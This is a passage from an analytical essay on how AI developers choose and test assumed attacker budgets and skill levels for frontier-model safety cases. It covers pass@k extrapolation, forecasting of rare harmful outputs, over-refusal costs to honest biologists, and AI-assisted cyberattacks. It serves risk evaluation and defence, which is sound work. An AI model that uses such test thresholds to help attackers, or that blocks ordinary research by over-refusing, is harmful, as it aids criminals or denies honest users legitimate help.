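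The results do not support choosing one grade of attacker as the worst case. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the OC1 amateurs, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. The estimated risk fell for OC5 espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Those decreases are probably not real, because Murray and colleagues trace them partly to the simulated specialists, whose ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates.

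In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) preferred a threshold stated in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That is still a good reason not to base a release decision on a single figure. But numbers make it easier to see where people disagree, for example over whether there are 10 gangs or 40.

### What each choice costs

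Assuming a stronger attacker makes tests more expensive. Testing the model in the first example on 50 separate targets, with the attacker's full budget for each, would cost $50,000 for the $1,000 attacker, $500,000 for the $10,000 attacker and $50 million for the $1 million attacker.

The model also crosses its threshold earlier, and some of the burden of the protections that follow falls on honest users. A filter meant to stop clumsy novices can focus on blatant questions. To stop experts who disguise their work as ordinary research, a developer has to refuse questions that real scientists ask, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million honest biologists and 100 attackers use a model. A light filter wrongly blocks 1% of the biologists, while a strict one blocks 10% but stops 40 more attackers.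 The strict filter therefore blocks 90,000 more honest people, or 2,250 for each additional attacker it stops. That may be worthwhile if those attackers could cause a pandemic, but not if they could easily get the same help elsewhere.

Heavier security also takes up staff time and slows down the researchers who use the weights.

A developer that assumes too weak an attacker may discover the mistake only after an attack. In the example with two groups, a developer that considers only attackers with $1,000 overlooks about a third of the expected break-ins.

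A developer unsure which attackers exist can still compare the consequences of assuming one that is too weak or too strong. Suppose extra protections cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage if a stronger attacker exists. They are worth buying if the chance of such an attacker is above 1% ($50 million divided by $5 billion). This favours assuming strong attackers when the possible harm is catastrophic. It doesn't justify planning for every imaginable attacker, because the protections may not stop a leading state, and a state with its own specialists may gain little from the model.

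### Estimating results at budgets testers can't afford

Testers who can't make as many attempts as an attacker have to extrapolate from fewer. A common method is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* explains that this can go wrong because the points on the line come from the same attempts, so they are not independent evidence, and because the early part of the curve may follow a different trend from the later part. The paper recommends fitting a beta distribution to the tasks' success rates and using more of the test attempts on the hardest tasks, which largely determine the success rate after many attempts.

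Testing more tasks can't fully replace making more attempts at each one. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of many tasks and solves half of them. It may have an even chance on every task, or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. A second attempt at each task would raise the share solved to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second. Testers can't distinguish these cases by adding more tasks with only one attempt at each.

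*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It also shows that if a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts each, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q, leaving aside sampling error. In the first example, 82% of tasks remain unsolved after the tester makes 20 attempts at each. After 200 attempts, the unsolved share could be anywhere from 0.82^10, about 13%, to 82%. The tester therefore knows only that an attacker with $10,000 would succeed between 18% and 87% of the time. The low figure is right if the model can never solve the remaining tasks, and the high one if all the tasks are equally hard.

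Testers can narrow the range by also counting how often the model solved each task. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task to calculate how much 16 attempts would show about the failure rate after 1,000. Across four combinations of model and task set, the highest failure rate consistent with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. For the mathematics problems with the 2,600-fold range, using 64 attempts per task reduced the uncertainty to about 3%. A few dozen extra attempts can therefore be very useful, although the number needed depends on the tasks.

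Attackers can also vary their questions instead of repeating one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured each request's probability of getting a harmful answer, however small, and extrapolated the trend among the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for spotting a rare failure before release, but they are too imprecise for a 50% threshold, because the true probability could be 50% when the forecast is 5%.

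A safety margin can allow for some of this uncertainty. Suppose testers can afford $1,000 per task but want to know whether an attacker with $10,000 would succeed at least half the time. If they cautiously assume that all the tasks are equally hard, they should raise the alarm when the model solves 6.7% of tasks within the smaller budget, because ten such attempts at a task would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10, or about 50%. This margin causes a false alarm if the model can solve only those 6.7% of tasks however much the attacker spends.

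When a test produces no successes, testers need even more attempts to rule out danger. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 50% chance against a particular target, they would need about 865 failures in a row. At $50 per attempt, that costs more than $43,000, over four times the attacker's budget.

These methods all assume that the attacker does roughly what the testers did, so they don't cover one who learns from failures, writes better scaffolding or lets the model work for longer. On the AI Security Institute's network The Last Ones, for example, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so extrapolating completion rates from shorter runs would have predicted no success at any budget. Testers have to try such changes to set a margin for them, since repeating the original test thousands of times would not reveal their effect.

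### Whether published budgets help attackers

Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta withholds the details of how someone could carry out its threat scenarios. Those details could serve as instructions, but that reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the budget a developer assumes an attacker has, since criminals already know how much money they have.

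Test results are riskier to publish than the assumed budget. If a developer announced that $3,450 buys an even chance of breaking into a company, it would be advertising the attack. If it announced that its safeguards withstood $50,000 of effort but not $60,000, it would be telling a gang how much to raise. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing the assumed attacker's budget as a broad range, such as $1,000 to $10,000, and giving exact test results only to regulators and outside reviewers.

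Publishing even a broad budget range reveals something, because a gang with $1 million would learn that the developer hadn't planned for an attacker with that much money. But the gang could find that out by trying, whereas customers, governments and potential victims usually have no other way to learn it. Some dollar figures are already public, such as Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak.

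### When the model supplies the skill

A more serious difficulty is that many frameworks describe attackers by their skill, which a model can provide. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical ability who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. Jackson and colleagues conclude that an attack's complexity no longer reliably indicates the attacker's sophistication.

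Skill grades can still be useful if they describe people's skill before they use the model. Goemans and colleagues measure uplift as a move up the scale, so a model is a concern if it lets a technical non-expert find or exploit flaws as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice". By that standard, the grades are still meaningful for the criminal who attacked 17 organisations, because the test should measure the gap between the person's own skill and the result. But testers need a record of what people at each grade could do without AI, which will become harder to collect as fewer people work without it.

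Goemans and colleagues also propose testing the least demanding attacks first, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves testing effort, but it could miss a model whose hints would help someone with a few years' experience but not a beginner.

Even with a good baseline, an attacker's skill is becoming a poorer predictor of what they can do. If anyone can get expert help from a model for $50, a developer that plans for "novices" has to plan for expert attacks. Money, laboratory equipment, existing access to a target and state protection will probably distinguish attackers for longer, because a model can't easily supply them.

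Grades based on money also change in meaning as prices change. If computing became ten times cheaper, an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could buy as much of it as an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could before. A limit in tokens would not depend on prices, but it would also go out of date, because a better model achieves more with the same number of tokens. A developer could instead keep the dollar figure fixed and remeasure what an attacker can do with that sum at each release and after large price cuts.
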